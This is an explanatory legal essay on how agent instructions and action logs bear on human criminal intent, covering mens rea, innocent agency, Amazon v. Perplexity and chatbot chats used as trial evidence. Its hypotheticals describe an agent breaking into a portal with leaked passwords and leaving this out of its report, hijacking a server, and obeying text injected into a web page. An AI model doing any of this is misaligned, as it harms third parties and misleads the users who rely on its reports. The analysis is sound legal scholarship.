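# Agent Instructions and Action Logs as Evidence of Human Intent

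## What the law means by intent, and what an AI agent leaves behind

An AI agent is a system, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, email or a command line. The user states the goal in ordinary language and leaves most of the steps to the agent. In *AI and the Law* (2025), the Law Commission, which recommends law reforms for England and Wales, gives the example of a person who asks for a holiday and an agent that chooses the place and books the flights and hotel.

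Sometimes one of the steps an agent takes is a crime. Nobody can prosecute the agent, because software is not a legal person, so prosecutors look instead to the developer who built the model, the deployer who configured the agent and put it to work, and the user who gave it the task (one person or firm may be all three). Their guilt usually depends on what they intended, knew or ignored. To find out, a court can read the instructions they gave and the record of what the agent then did.

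Most offences combine a wrongful act with a state of mind, which lawyers call the mental element or mens rea. The mental element can determine both the offence and the sentence. The Law Commission's *Homicide Offences* (2026) explains that, under current English law, a person who unlawfully kills intending death or really serious harm commits murder and must receive a life sentence. Someone who kills by the same act but intends only slight injury commits manslaughter, and the judge may impose a much shorter sentence.

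We use one invented case throughout. The owner of a small firm tells an agent, "Get me our rival's price list by Friday. I don't need to know how." The rival shows its prices only to customers, who log in to a portal. The agent finds a customer's password in a batch of leaked credentials posted online, logs in, downloads the list and delivers it on Thursday. The owner never mentioned the portal or any password.

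Logging in like that is the sort of thing computer-misuse laws forbid. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and thereby obtains information. England's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intent to secure access and knowledge that the access is unauthorised. Whether the agent's login counts as the owner's act is a separate question. Lawyers approach it through innocent agency, the doctrine that a person can commit a crime through someone who lacks the guilt it requires. For now, this section assumes that the login does count as the owner's act.

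### Four states of mind

American lawyers take their vocabulary for intent largely from the *Model Penal Code*. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published it in 1962 as a template for state legislatures. Its definitions of culpability have influenced American criminal law more than any other part of the Code, according to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), an article in the Rutgers law review. The Code has force only where a legislature enacts it, as New Hampshire's did almost word for word in its *General Requirements of Culpability*. Under that statute, a person is guilty of a felony or misdemeanor only if they acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently.

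Section 2.02 applies those four terms separately to each element of an offence. For the price list, the two elements that matter are entry into the portal, which is a result of the owner's order, and the lack of permission, which is a circumstance.

A person acts *purposely* towards a result when causing it is their "conscious object", and towards a circumstance when they know of it, or believe or hope that it exists. The owner must therefore have wanted the agent to get into the portal, not just to obtain the price list, and must have known, believed or hoped that it would do so without permission. She would meet this test if she had read about the leaked passwords and gave the order hoping the agent would find one. She would also meet it if she planned for the agent to try the public sources first and break in only if they failed, because under the Code a conditional purpose still counts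 unless the condition removes the harm the offence exists to prevent.

A person acts with *knowledge* if they are aware of the relevant circumstances and aware that the result is "practically certain" to follow, whether or not they want it. An owner who would have been just as happy with a printed brochure has knowledge if she realises that no brochure exists, that only customers can see the prices, and that this agent will get in by whatever route it finds. Her remark about not needing to know how also raises the question of wilful blindness (strongly suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it), which many courts treat as knowledge.

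*Recklessness.* A person is reckless if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same position. Suppose the agent had guessed a supplier's password the month before to finish an errand, and the owner had noticed. She thinks it might do something similar to the rival, but sends it anyway and gives it the same freedom. The risk seems hard to justify when all she stands to gain is a look at the rival's prices.

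*Negligence.* An owner who never thought about the method can be negligent at most. Under the Code, she is negligent if she should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and her failure to notice it was a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take. The same order, carrying the same risk, can be reckless or negligent depending on whether she was aware of the risk.

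Whether the owner is guilty depends on which of these mental states she had. The owner who hoped for a stolen password clearly falls within the federal and English computer-misuse offences, if the login counts as hers. An owner who only knew what would happen probably does too. The reckless owner and the negligent owner are most likely not guilty of either offence, since they neither intended nor knew of an unauthorised login, but they might be guilty under another statute that requires a less serious mental state. Where a statute prescribes no mental state, the Code by default requires at least recklessness, so negligence is not enough. Proof of a more serious mental state also satisfies a requirement for a lesser one, so a defendant charged with recklessness cannot avoid conviction by showing that she acted on purpose.

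Federal crimes do not follow the Code's scheme exactly. *Artificial Guilt?*, a Just Security guide for American practitioners, explains that most ordinary federal offences require the defendant to have acted "knowingly", which means with awareness of the facts that made the conduct criminal. Ignorance of the law is no defence to these offences. Some regulatory offences require the defendant to have acted "willfully", which means also knowing that the conduct was unlawful.

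### Direct and oblique intention in England

English law has no equivalent code. The mental elements come from individual statutes and from the courts. *The Crown Court Compendium* (Maddison, Ormerod and colleagues, 2024), the handbook judges use to instruct juries, collects them. It starts with direct intention, the ordinary meaning of the word, which is that a person intends a result if they act in order to bring it about. Neither the chance of success nor the motive matters. An owner who acts to get the agent into the portal intends the break-in even if she expects the agent to refuse, and even if her only ultimate aim is to keep her firm alive.

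Oblique intention covers a result the defendant did not aim at. The leading case is *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), decided by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. The defendant had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. Prosecutors accepted that he had not wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told the jury that it could find intention if the father had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and the jury convicted him of murder. The Lords replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Lord Steyn reasoned that "substantial risk" describes recklessness, so the judge's direction had blurred the line between recklessness and intention. The correct test is whether serious harm was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and whether the defendant appreciated that it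 was.

It is unclear whether such foresight is itself intention or only evidence of it. Lord Steyn wrote that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result", which sounds like a definition. But under the specimen jury questions from Maddison and colleagues, jurors who decide that the result was virtually certain and that the defendant realised it must still ask whether the defendant intended it, and they may answer no. The question doesn't arise under the Code, which calls this state of mind knowledge and reserves purpose for what people actually aim at. Lord Steyn also limited his statement to murder and allowed that "intent" may mean something different elsewhere, though the courts appear to use his test across the criminal law.

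Oblique intention may be of little use to prosecutors in cases involving agents. An agent given a vague goal might find the price list in an old email, ask the owner for help, refuse or fail. If she foresaw any of these as a real possibility, she did not foresee a break-in as virtually certain. The case is different if she knew that there was only one way in and that the agent would take it.

Recklessness, however, is somewhat easier to prove in England. Under the House of Lords' 2003 decision in *R v G*, a person is reckless if they are aware of a risk and take it when doing so is unreasonable in the circumstances known to them. The risk need not be "substantial", and taking it need not be a gross deviation from acceptable conduct. A defendant who recognised the risk and then put it out of their mind still counts as aware of it.

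### Inferring what nobody can see

Courts infer intent from evidence because they can't observe it directly. English judges tell jurors to draw conclusions from what the defendant did and said before, during and after the event. In one specimen direction from Maddison and colleagues, about a punch that broke a man's face, the jury considers how hard the blow was, what the doctor thought of the injuries, and the words that the victim remembers and the defendant denies. American practice is similar. *The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, cites *Morissette v. United States*, a case about the theft of government property in which the Supreme Court insisted on criminal intent as a basic principle but accepted that juries ordinarily infer it from circumstantial evidence.

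A jury does not have to infer, however, that a defendant intended a result just because it was predictable. In 1960 the House of Lords ruled that a killer was deemed to have foreseen whatever a reasonable person in his place would have foreseen. Critics attacked the ruling, and Parliament reversed it in section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967. A jury may now infer that a defendant intended the natural and probable result of an act, but it must consider all the evidence. If an agent's break-in was a predictable result of its owner's order, that is evidence of what she intended, but it is not conclusive.

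Two American prosecutions illustrate what such evidence looks like in a business. Backpage was a classified-advertising site whose staff edited prostitution advertisements to hide what they were and coached advertisers on getting past its filters. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more. FedEx carried parcels for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but served them as it served everyone else. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial. Just Security attributes the contrast partly to how detailed the help was and how closely it was tailored to the crime. That seems right for Backpage, but FedEx is weaker evidence because the government never explained why it dropped the case and no court reached a verdict.

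In a criminal trial the prosecution must prove guilt, including any intent the offence requires, beyond reasonable doubt. English judges now prefer to tell jurors that they must be "sure", and treat the two phrases as equivalent. When one jury asked about "100% certainty", the judge answered that total certainty was not required, and the Court of Appeal approved that answer. But *Are you sure?* (McKeown, Keane and Stares, 2026) reports a survey that found a serious risk of jurors taking "sure" to mean "absolutely certain". Michael Zander has pointed out in the New Law Journal that the direction has stayed essentially the same for decades, including in the 2025 edition of the judges' handbook. The Judicial College last updated the handbook in March 2026.

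In a civil claim, such as one by the rival for its losses, the claimant need only show that a fact is more likely than not to be true, which American lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence. Courts avoid putting figures on these standards, but a judge who thought it 70 per cent likely that the owner hoped for a break-in would have to acquit her of a crime that requires proof of that hope, and could still find against her on the same point in a civil case.

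### From the system prompt to the final report

An agent works in a loop. The model reads its instructions and everything that has happened so far, then writes either a message or a request to use a tool. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model reads it all again. A long task may repeat this loop hundreds of times. The full sequence of messages, tool calls and results is called the trajectory. The action log is the stored record of the trajectory, and it may omit parts. The text comes from several sources, as the price-list task shows.

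| Part | Who writes it | In the price-list task |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt: standing instructions the model reads before any task | Usually the deployer, here the company that sells the agent | Obey the law; ask before using outside websites |
| User prompt: the task itself | The user | The owner's two sentences |
| Reasoning trace: text produced while working out what to do | The model | A note that the prices are behind a login and that leaked passwords might work |
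| Tool call: a request to search, click, send or run something | The model | A web search, then a login with the customer's password, then a download |
| Tool result: what comes back | Outsiders or their software | The leaked credentials, the portal's pages, the price file |
| Approval request | The model or the deployer's software asks; the user answers | "Allow outside websites for this task?" The owner clicks yes |
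| Final report | The model | The list, with a line calling it current and nothing about the login |

The owner contributed only two sentences and one click to all this. She may never have seen the system prompt, so its order to obey the law shows the seller's caution rather than hers, unless she knew of it and relied on it. The model wrote most of the rest, including a reasoning trace that may not reflect what determined its action. Some of the text came from strangers, which can matter because a web page may contain instructions that divert an agent from its task.

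The order of events also matters, because the mental element must exist at the time of the offence. The owner's click came before the login, so it bears directly on what she had in mind, although she could learn very little from a request that named neither the portal nor the password. She read the final report afterwards, so it cannot have influenced her original order, but a jury may draw conclusions from her reaction to it. If she learns about the login and then sends the agent back for next month's prices, she starts the second task with knowledge she may have lacked in the first.

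Much of the log reads like someone making plans, so a reader may ask what the agent itself intended. Gervais and Nay think the law could sometimes treat an agent's conduct as intentional for particular purposes, because they see legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility, not a description of anyone's inner life. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom they cite, describe AI programs as risky agents that have no intentions. This disagreement matters little here, because Gervais and Nay would also attribute the conduct to identifiable humans and firms. Under current criminal law, the Law Commission says the question is whether the relevant person had the required knowledge, "not whether the AI system had".

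Asking that question can lead to everyone being acquitted. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI system handles all its messages to investors. The system learns that false statements sell better and sends them, and no employee checks. The English offence requires that the maker of a false statement knew it was false or was reckless about it. Nobody at the company knew of any particular statement, so prosecutors would have to prove recklessness, meaning that someone knew the system might send false statements and unreasonably decided to run it. If they cannot, no one is guilty, although investors were deceived. The owner in the price-list case is more exposed to liability than that company, because she chose the target, set the deadline and wrote that she did not need to know the method.

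## When a person acts through an AI agent

The owner in the price-list case never typed the customer's password. To convict her of logging in to the portal, a court needs a legal reason to treat the agent's login as her own act. The doctrine of innocent agency provides that reason when the go-between is human.

### The nurse, the child and the poison

*11.3 Innocent agency*, part of the Attorney-General's Department's official guide to Australia's federal Criminal Code, describes the classic case, *R v Michael*, decided in England in 1840. A mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a vial of poison, told her it was medicine and asked her to give it to the baby. The nurse did not, but her five-year-old son found the vial and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder.

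The mother had the mental element for murder because she intended the baby to die. The boy did the killing, but he was too young to be guilty and knew nothing about the poison, so the law treats his act as hers. She is guilty as a principal, meaning the person who committed the crime. Traditionally, she could not be an accessory, meaning someone who helped or encouraged another person's crime, because the boy had committed none. Without the doctrine of innocent agency, the law would have treated a mother who used a child more leniently than one who hired a killer.

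The same reasoning covers intermediaries who are insane, deceived or acting under threats. A drug importer commits the offence of importation when an unwitting courier carries the drugs into Australia. The law can also combine the two people's acts. If a fraudster posts a false order for goods and sends a dupe to collect them, the lie and the collection together make up the offence of obtaining by deception. A crime involving an AI agent often has a similar structure, in which a person sends a message and the agent takes the harmful step.

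### The statutory versions

England left innocent agency to the judges. Elsewhere, legislators wrote versions of it down, and their wording affects whether it can apply to software.

| Law | Key words | What may carry out the act |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law, 18 U.S.C. 2(b) | "willfully causes an act to be done" | Unspecified |
| Model Penal Code, 2.06(2)(a) | causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to engage in the conduct | A person |
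| Australian Criminal Code, section 11.3 | "procures conduct of another person" | A person |
| German Criminal Code, section 25(1) | commits the offence "through another" | Another, which lawyers take to mean a person |
| Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, article 25(3)(a) | commits the crime "through another person" | A person |

The federal version is the easiest to apply to an AI agent. It requires an act that would be a crime if the defendant or someone else performed it directly, and it doesn't limit how the defendant gets the act done.

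German lawyers call the doctrine indirect perpetration and base it on the control that the perpetrator, or *Hintermann* ("man behind"), has over the person who commits the act. They extend it to leaders who control a hierarchy, even when the subordinates are guilty too. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) explains that the International Criminal Court adopted the theory in 2008. The Rome Statute covers crimes committed through another person "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". Australian prosecutors don't have to prove the intermediary's innocence either. So the difficulty with software is whether it counts as a "person", and it hardly matters whether it can be "innocent".

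The doctrine had critics long before anyone applied it to AI, including Peter Alldridge in *The Doctrine of Innocent Agency* (1990). One reason for unease is that some crimes are easier than others to commit through somebody else. Anyone can kill through a child, because killing only means causing a death, but other offences depend on who the defendant is. In *Cogan and Leak* (1976), an English court held that a husband could be guilty of raping his wife through a man he had deceived, although the law then exempted husbands who did the act themselves. The Australian Code avoids this result by requiring that the conduct would have been an offence if the defendant had engaged in it personally, so a defendant keeps any personal exemption.

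Under that test, if a customer of the rival firm tells an agent to log in to the portal with the customer's own password, the agent's login would not ordinarily be an offence, because the customer could lawfully have logged in personally. This reasoning does not help the price-list owner, who has no account.

### A tool or another person

Software is not a person in any of these systems, and courts are reluctant to stretch criminal statutes to reach a defendant. On the simplest view, they don't need to, because the user of an AI agent is a direct perpetrator using an elaborate tool, just as somebody who fires a gun kills directly and not "through" the gun.

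Coco takes this view of international crimes. Some scholars compare an AI weapon to an innocent agent, citing the Rome Statute, under which it doesn't matter whether the intermediary is responsible. Coco objects that an AI system is literally an instrument, rather than something merely used like one. He imagines a cyberwarfare specialist who corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it classifies hospitals and shelters as military targets. The enemy's forces unknowingly deploy the corrupted system, and it strikes civilians. Coco would treat the specialist as if he had pulled a trigger, while Marco Sassòli, whom he cites, calls the same kind of case indirect perpetration. Coco thinks the label matters little, because the specialist is a perpetrator either way.

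The label can matter more in domestic law, because the answer may depend on the verb in the statute. England's Computer Misuse Act applies to someone who "causes a computer to perform any function" with the required intent and knowledge. The price-list owner caused a computer to perform a function when she sent her prompt, so an English prosecutor would hardly need innocent agency. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to whoever "accesses" a computer, which leaves more room for argument about who accessed it. A federal prosecutor could try to avoid that argument by charging under section 2(b) that she wilfully caused the login.

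Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that "a tool" no longer describes AI agents, because they plan, use other software and act in the world. This is a fair account of what agents do, but he accepts that the law still treats them as software or property. An instrument also doesn't have to be passive. Gabriel Hallevy, a criminal-law scholar who has written about AI since 2010, points out that a dog, unlike a screwdriver, can carry out an order. If a man sets his dog on a neighbour, the dog decides where to bite, but the man is still responsible for the attack.

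The tool theory seems right for one person with one agent. It is less helpful when a company supplies the agent, runs part of it and lets a customer direct it, because a court must then decide whether the company or the customer is using the tool.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit faced that problem in *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*. The reporter Brittain described the case as one of the first to consider who could be liable for an AI agent's actions.

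Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, with an optional agent that the court called the Assistant. Users can tell the Assistant to find and buy something on Amazon. Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in the store. Perplexity declined to send a "user-agent string", a label that would have let Amazon detect and block the agent. Amazon tried other technical blocks and sent a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California statute.

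In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order meant to keep things as they are until trial, although she thought the question was close. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) report in *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* that temporary stays prevented the injunction from taking effect. On 4 August a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside.

The panel's reasoning depended on the route the data took, and Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes that route. Comet runs on the user's own computer. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site. Only the browser exchanges data with Amazon. Perplexity argued that none of its computers had entered Amazon's, and that any intent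 to reach password-protected pages belonged to the user. Amazon replied that servers that direct the Assistant's work inside a customer's account are not passive.

The judges agreed with Perplexity that its servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. They also decided that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity had not used the Assistant as a tool to get in. They relied on *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court said that access means entering a computer system or part of one. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions was not entry. The judges also ruled out the Assistant as the one accessing Amazon, because the statute punishes "whoever" does so and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

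Courts reached different results in two earlier cases about Facebook. In *Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the court focused on permission and largely assumed that access had occurred. In *BrandTotal* (2022), a district court found no access by a browser extension that passively collected data Facebook had already sent to users. The Assistant was more active than that extension, but with both tools the company's servers had no direct contact with the website.

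The panel also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity break in. Yet the panel's own answer treats those users as the ones who accessed Amazon. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against them. Their best defence is probably that they have accounts and Amazon lets them log in.

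The California claim got less attention than it deserved. That statute also covers "causing" a computer "to be accessed", and a company whose servers direct where an agent goes may have caused the access. The panel held that the two claims "rise and fall together" because both focus on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and it had already decided that this person was the user.

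The ruling is narrower than its language about tools might suggest. At this stage Amazon had to show, among other things, that it was likely to win, and the panel decided only that it was not likely to. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the panel also found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak and thought an injunction would harm consumer choice. The panel wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It left tort claims open and confirmed that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service.

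Ropes & Gray observe that a different design could lead to a different result. Some agents run in a data centre and contact websites from there. If the price-list owner's agent works that way, the seller's computers, not hers, logged in to the rival's portal. It would be odd if that made the seller guilty of the crime instead of her. The route of the data may show whose machine entered the portal, but it is poor evidence of who wanted the break-in.

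On 18 August, Amazon asked for a larger group of the court's judges to rehear the case (Yona, 2026). A software industry association supported the request in a brief, arguing that the panel had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant and left it unclear when an operator is responsible for its agent's actions (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court denied the request on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

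Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. It accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that facts about Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law. But the August ruling depended so heavily on how Comet worked that new facts about Perplexity's servers could still matter.

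### Can an agent's choice break the chain?

Even if the agent is the owner's tool, she is liable only if she caused what it did. The Attorney-General's Department illustrates this requirement with a drunk driver. A passenger who openly plies the driver with alcohol aids the offence, while one who secretly spikes the driver's drinks procures it, because the driver never chose to drive drunk.

The leading English authority on such choices is *R v Kennedy (No 2)*. Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. In 2007 the House of Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction. It held that Kennedy had not caused the man to take the heroin, because the man was an adult who knew what it was and freely chose to take it.

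An agent also chooses, in a sense. The price-list agent, for example, logged in with a stolen password even though it had other options. Krook describes the resulting "responsibility gap", in which the software cannot be prosecuted and the developer and the user may escape prosecution too, because neither could predict what the agent would do.

But the rule in *Kennedy* does not extend that far. The Lords based it on respect for the free will of informed adults and made allowances for children and for people acting under duress or by mistake, who are the usual innocent agents. An AI agent has no responsibility for the law to respect. If its choice of method broke the chain of causation, a person could escape liability by buying a more resourceful agent. Coco cites scholars who reach a similar conclusion because humans ultimately define how these systems work, though he adds that it still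 matters which risks the humans foresaw and accepted.

Under the Model Penal Code, a result that differs from the one the defendant had in mind does not count against her if it is "too remote or accidental". This exception covers freak events. If an agent tries a leaked password because its user wants something behind a login, that is not a freak event, particularly if similar agents have done it before.

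A human stranger is much more likely to break the chain of causation. Suppose someone hid text in a web page telling any visiting agent to log in to the portal with the stolen password, and the owner's agent did so. The stranger made a free and informed choice to cause a break-in, and would be using the owner's agent much as Coco's specialist used the enemy's weapon. The owner supplied the agent and its task, but it would be hard to say that she caused the login.

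### The order, the shortcut and the detour

Hallevy proposed three models of liability for crimes involving AI. In perpetration via another, a programmer or user commits the crime through the AI, which is treated as an innocent agent. Under the natural-probable-consequence model, people who did not plan the offence are liable if they should have foreseen it. Direct liability would punish the AI itself. Coco rejects this because AI lacks the mental states that crimes require and cannot experience punishment, and Krook finds it impractical. The other two models can be applied to variations of the price-list case.

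*The agent does what it was told.* The owner pastes in the customer's password and writes, "Log in with this and download the prices." Whether this is perpetration through another or direct perpetration with a tool, the login is her act. She may still have a defence if, for example, the customer had falsely told her that the rival allowed password sharing, because she would then have ordered the login without knowing that it was unauthorised.

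*The agent finds its own way to what she wanted.* This is the original case. The prosecution could cite *Michael*, where the mother was guilty even though she never planned for the boy to give the poison. But she wanted the death, which was itself the crime, so the unexpected route did not affect her intent. The owner wanted a price list, which is lawful to want, and the only crime was in how the agent got it. A court could decide that the owner caused the login and still find that she never intended one.

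Hallevy's natural-probable-consequence model was designed for this situation, but it helps prosecutors less than it appears to. If the user planned no crime, the model supports liability only for offences that require no more than negligence, and the computer-misuse offences here require more. If she did plan a crime, the model treats her as having intended any further offence that the AI predictably commits while carrying it out. This is hard to reconcile with English law, because in *R v Jogee* (2016) the UK Supreme Court abandoned a similar rule for human accomplices and held that foreseeing another person's further crime is only evidence of intending it.

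*The agent does something else altogether.* Once inside the portal, it takes over the rival's server and uses it to mine cryptocurrency, which has nothing to do with prices. The agent would not have been there without the owner's order, but she did not procure the crime in the Australian sense of intentionally bringing it about. She is probably not guilty unless she knew that the agent tended to do such things and recklessness is enough for the offence.

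The last two cases can be hard to tell apart. If the agent took over the server to get the computing power it needed to download a very large price file, the takeover served her errand. A court would need to know what the agent was doing at the time, and the owner may not know.

### When the agent hires people

AI agents can also act through humans. Krook describes agents that hire "taskers" through gig-work sites such as Fiverr and Upwork, and through RentAHuman, a newer platform built for this purpose. In February 2026, an agent on RentAHuman advertised for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to its user, David, at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30. Krook worries that an agent could divide a serious crime into errands that seem just as harmless, so that no tasker knows the whole plan.

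Suppose the price-list agent, unable to log in, pays a courier to collect a folder from the rival's reception desk. If the courier believes that the folder belongs to the client, he is a traditional innocent agent and counts as "another person" under every statute that requires one. The software is only the means by which somebody's instructions reached him. An owner who had ordered the theft would be in much the same position as the mother in *Michael*.

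If the courier realises that he is stealing, he is guilty himself, and under *Kennedy* his free choice means that the owner did not cause the theft. She could at most be an accessory. English law would require her to have intentionally encouraged or assisted him, which is difficult to show if she doesn't know that he exists.

Krook describes three situations in which responsibility may disappear. In the first, the user asks for something lawful and the agent goes beyond the instructions. In the second, the user is anonymous and nobody can establish what they wanted. In the third, the user orders a crime from a team of agents, which recruit human taskers. The user in the third case is guilty on ordinary principles, but the police have to find them and trace the orders, whereas the user in the first may be easy to find and guilty of nothing. Krook would make it an offence to knowingly bypass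 an agent's safeguards, and would hold users and taskers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. Strict liability seems harsh on a courier who carried a folder in good faith.

### The mental element remains to be proved

Innocent agency attributes another's act to the defendant, but it does not establish the defendant's state of mind. Section 11.3 of the Australian Code explicitly requires the defendant to have the required fault element for every physical element of the offence. The Model Penal Code requires the culpability that the crime demands, and the federal statute requires the defendant to cause the act "willfully". The same is true when a person uses a tool directly, since proof that someone fired a gun does not show that they meant to.

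One of Coco's scenarios shows why that gap matters. A general sends an autonomous weapon into a city although he knows it has mistaken civilians for combatants before. The weapon mistakes a school for an enemy compound and kills dozens of children and teachers. The attack is easy to attribute to him. But the Rome Statute normally requires that he meant to cause the result or knew it would follow in the ordinary course of events, and a general who only took a risk did neither. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for the war crime of attacking civilians, so he could be guilty under its approach. Coco expects the difficulty of proving what users knew about a system's likely behaviour to prevent many prosecutions.

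If the defendant is a company, a court must also decide whose state of mind counts as the company's, and a few offences require no proof of intent. For an individual charged with an ordinary crime, the prosecution needs evidence of what the defendant wanted or knew. The mother in *Michael* lied to the nurse about what was in the vial, which is hard to explain unless she wanted the baby poisoned. The price-list owner told no lie, and the two sentences she wrote are consistent both with hoping for a break-in and with never having thought about the method.

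## What instructions show about the person who gave them

A question to a chatbot, like a diary entry or a web search, may reveal what somebody was thinking about, but the chatbot only answers it. An instruction to an agent may reveal the same thing, and it also starts the agent working. The price-list owner's two sentences are therefore part of the conduct that a court would examine, as well as evidence of what she had in mind.

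An order is usually better evidence of purpose than a question. A person who asks how thieves get into customer portals may run a portal and want to keep thieves out, so a prosecutor has to show that the person went on to form a plan and act on it. A person who tells an agent to get into a portal has already stated the result they want.

Sometimes an instruction alone is enough for a conviction. Under England's Computer Misuse Act, trying to get into a computer without permission can be an offence even if the attempt fails. An owner who tells her agent "Log in with this stolen password" has probably committed this offence even if the agent refuses. Only asking a chatbot whether stolen passwords work would not be the same offence, because she isn't trying to get in.

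Whether an instruction suggests improper intent can depend on the role of the person who gave it. In a $61 million lawsuit over a Houston explosion that killed three people, an expert witness hired by 3M used ChatGPT to write significant portions of his report, and his prompts became public. 404 Media's *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* takes its title from them. That wording sets the conclusion before the analysis, which is damaging for a witness who owes the court an independent opinion. A lawyer drafting a closing speech could properly type the same thing.

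### Chatbot conversations in criminal cases

The best-known example is the prosecution of Jonathan Rinderknecht, an Uber driver accused of starting a brush fire above Los Angeles just after midnight on 1 January 2025. Prosecutors said the fire smouldered underground until strong winds revived it six days later as the Palisades Fire, which killed 12 people. They charged him with destroying property by fire, arson affecting property used in interstate commerce, and setting timber afire, although nobody saw him light anything.

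*Mistrial declared after jury deadlocks in arson trial* (Ding and Weber, 2026) reports that investigators read thousands of Rinderknecht's conversations with ChatGPT. In one he asked, "Why am I so angry all the time?" According to MyNewsLA's *ATF Agent Reveals Palisades Arson Suspect's Fire-Focused Internet Use in Testimony* (2026), the lead investigator testified that Rinderknecht treated ChatGPT "like a diary" and often asked it for pictures of "forests burning". In July 2024 he requested an image with Mother Nature on one side and corporations on the other. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (2026) reports that he cursed at the chatbot when it objected that a scene was too violent.

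Judge Anne Hwang let jurors see these prompts but not the pictures, which the defence had called very prejudicial, according to News Times' *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (2026). That seems sensible, because the prompts were Rinderknecht's own words, whereas the software had decided how the flames would look. The prompts were also orders, and his anger at the refusal shows that he wanted them carried out, but they were orders for a picture.

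In the most contested message, sent while firefighters were at work, Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if their cigarette starts a fire. He made a screen recording of the exchange. In the criminal complaint, quoted by Fortune (2025), investigators concluded that he wanted to "create evidence regarding a more innocent explanation". But a smoker who feared that he had started a fire by accident might ask the same question, and might keep a copy if he expected people to blame him. The two readings lead to different verdicts, because the federal arson offences require malice.

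Steven Haney, Rinderknecht's lawyer, pointed out that his client had never searched for anything about arson, told ChatGPT he wanted to start a fire, or asked for a picture of himself doing so. In June 2026 the jury split 10 to 2 in favour of acquittal and the judge declared a mistrial. One of the ten, who gave her name as Syrena, was angry that prosecutors had attacked Rinderknecht's character "for just being human". "I talk to ChatGPT all the time," she said in Firehouse's *Mistrial in Palisades Wildfire Case was Correct, Los Angeles Firefighter Says*. She also thought there was too little proof and that firefighters should have noticed the smouldering, so her vote was not based only on the chats.

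A second jury convicted Rinderknecht on 20 November 2026, after a 14-day retrial. He faces up to 40 years in prison at his sentencing in March. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former L.A. Resident Found Guilty of Federal Charges* (2026) describes evidence that he was angry and lonely that New Year's Eve, and that he kept playing a rap song whose video shows things on fire. One juror told reporters that the strongest evidence was "the defendant's own testimony", according to MyNewsLA's *Ex-Uber Driver Convicted in Palisades Fire Arson Trial* (2026). Rinderknecht had testified that he was on the hill with a lighter on a calm night, with nobody else there and no fireworks in sight.

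The chats probably do not explain why the two trials ended differently. Prosecutors had dropped the timber charge and limited one of the others to the first, smaller fire. Abel (2026) reports in *Rinderknecht retrial about to begin in Los Angeles* that the judge was also inclined to tell the new jurors to ignore whether firefighters had put that fire out properly. The firefighters' handling of it had been one of Syrena's reasons for doubt.

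In other cases the messages describe the crime itself. Ryan Schaefer, a student in Missouri, damaged 17 vehicles in a university car park while drunk. About ten minutes after leaving, he began an hour-long conversation with ChatGPT in which he wrote, "I was smashing the windshields of random fs cars", and asked whether he would go to jail. Tech Times UK's *Don't Admit Anything* (2026) reports that the chatbot warned him that messages could become evidence. Police found the conversation after he handed over his phone and password. He pleaded guilty to felony property damage and received five years' probation and 200 hours of community service. A confession like his helps prosecutors because it identifies who did the damage and makes it hard to argue that it was an accident.

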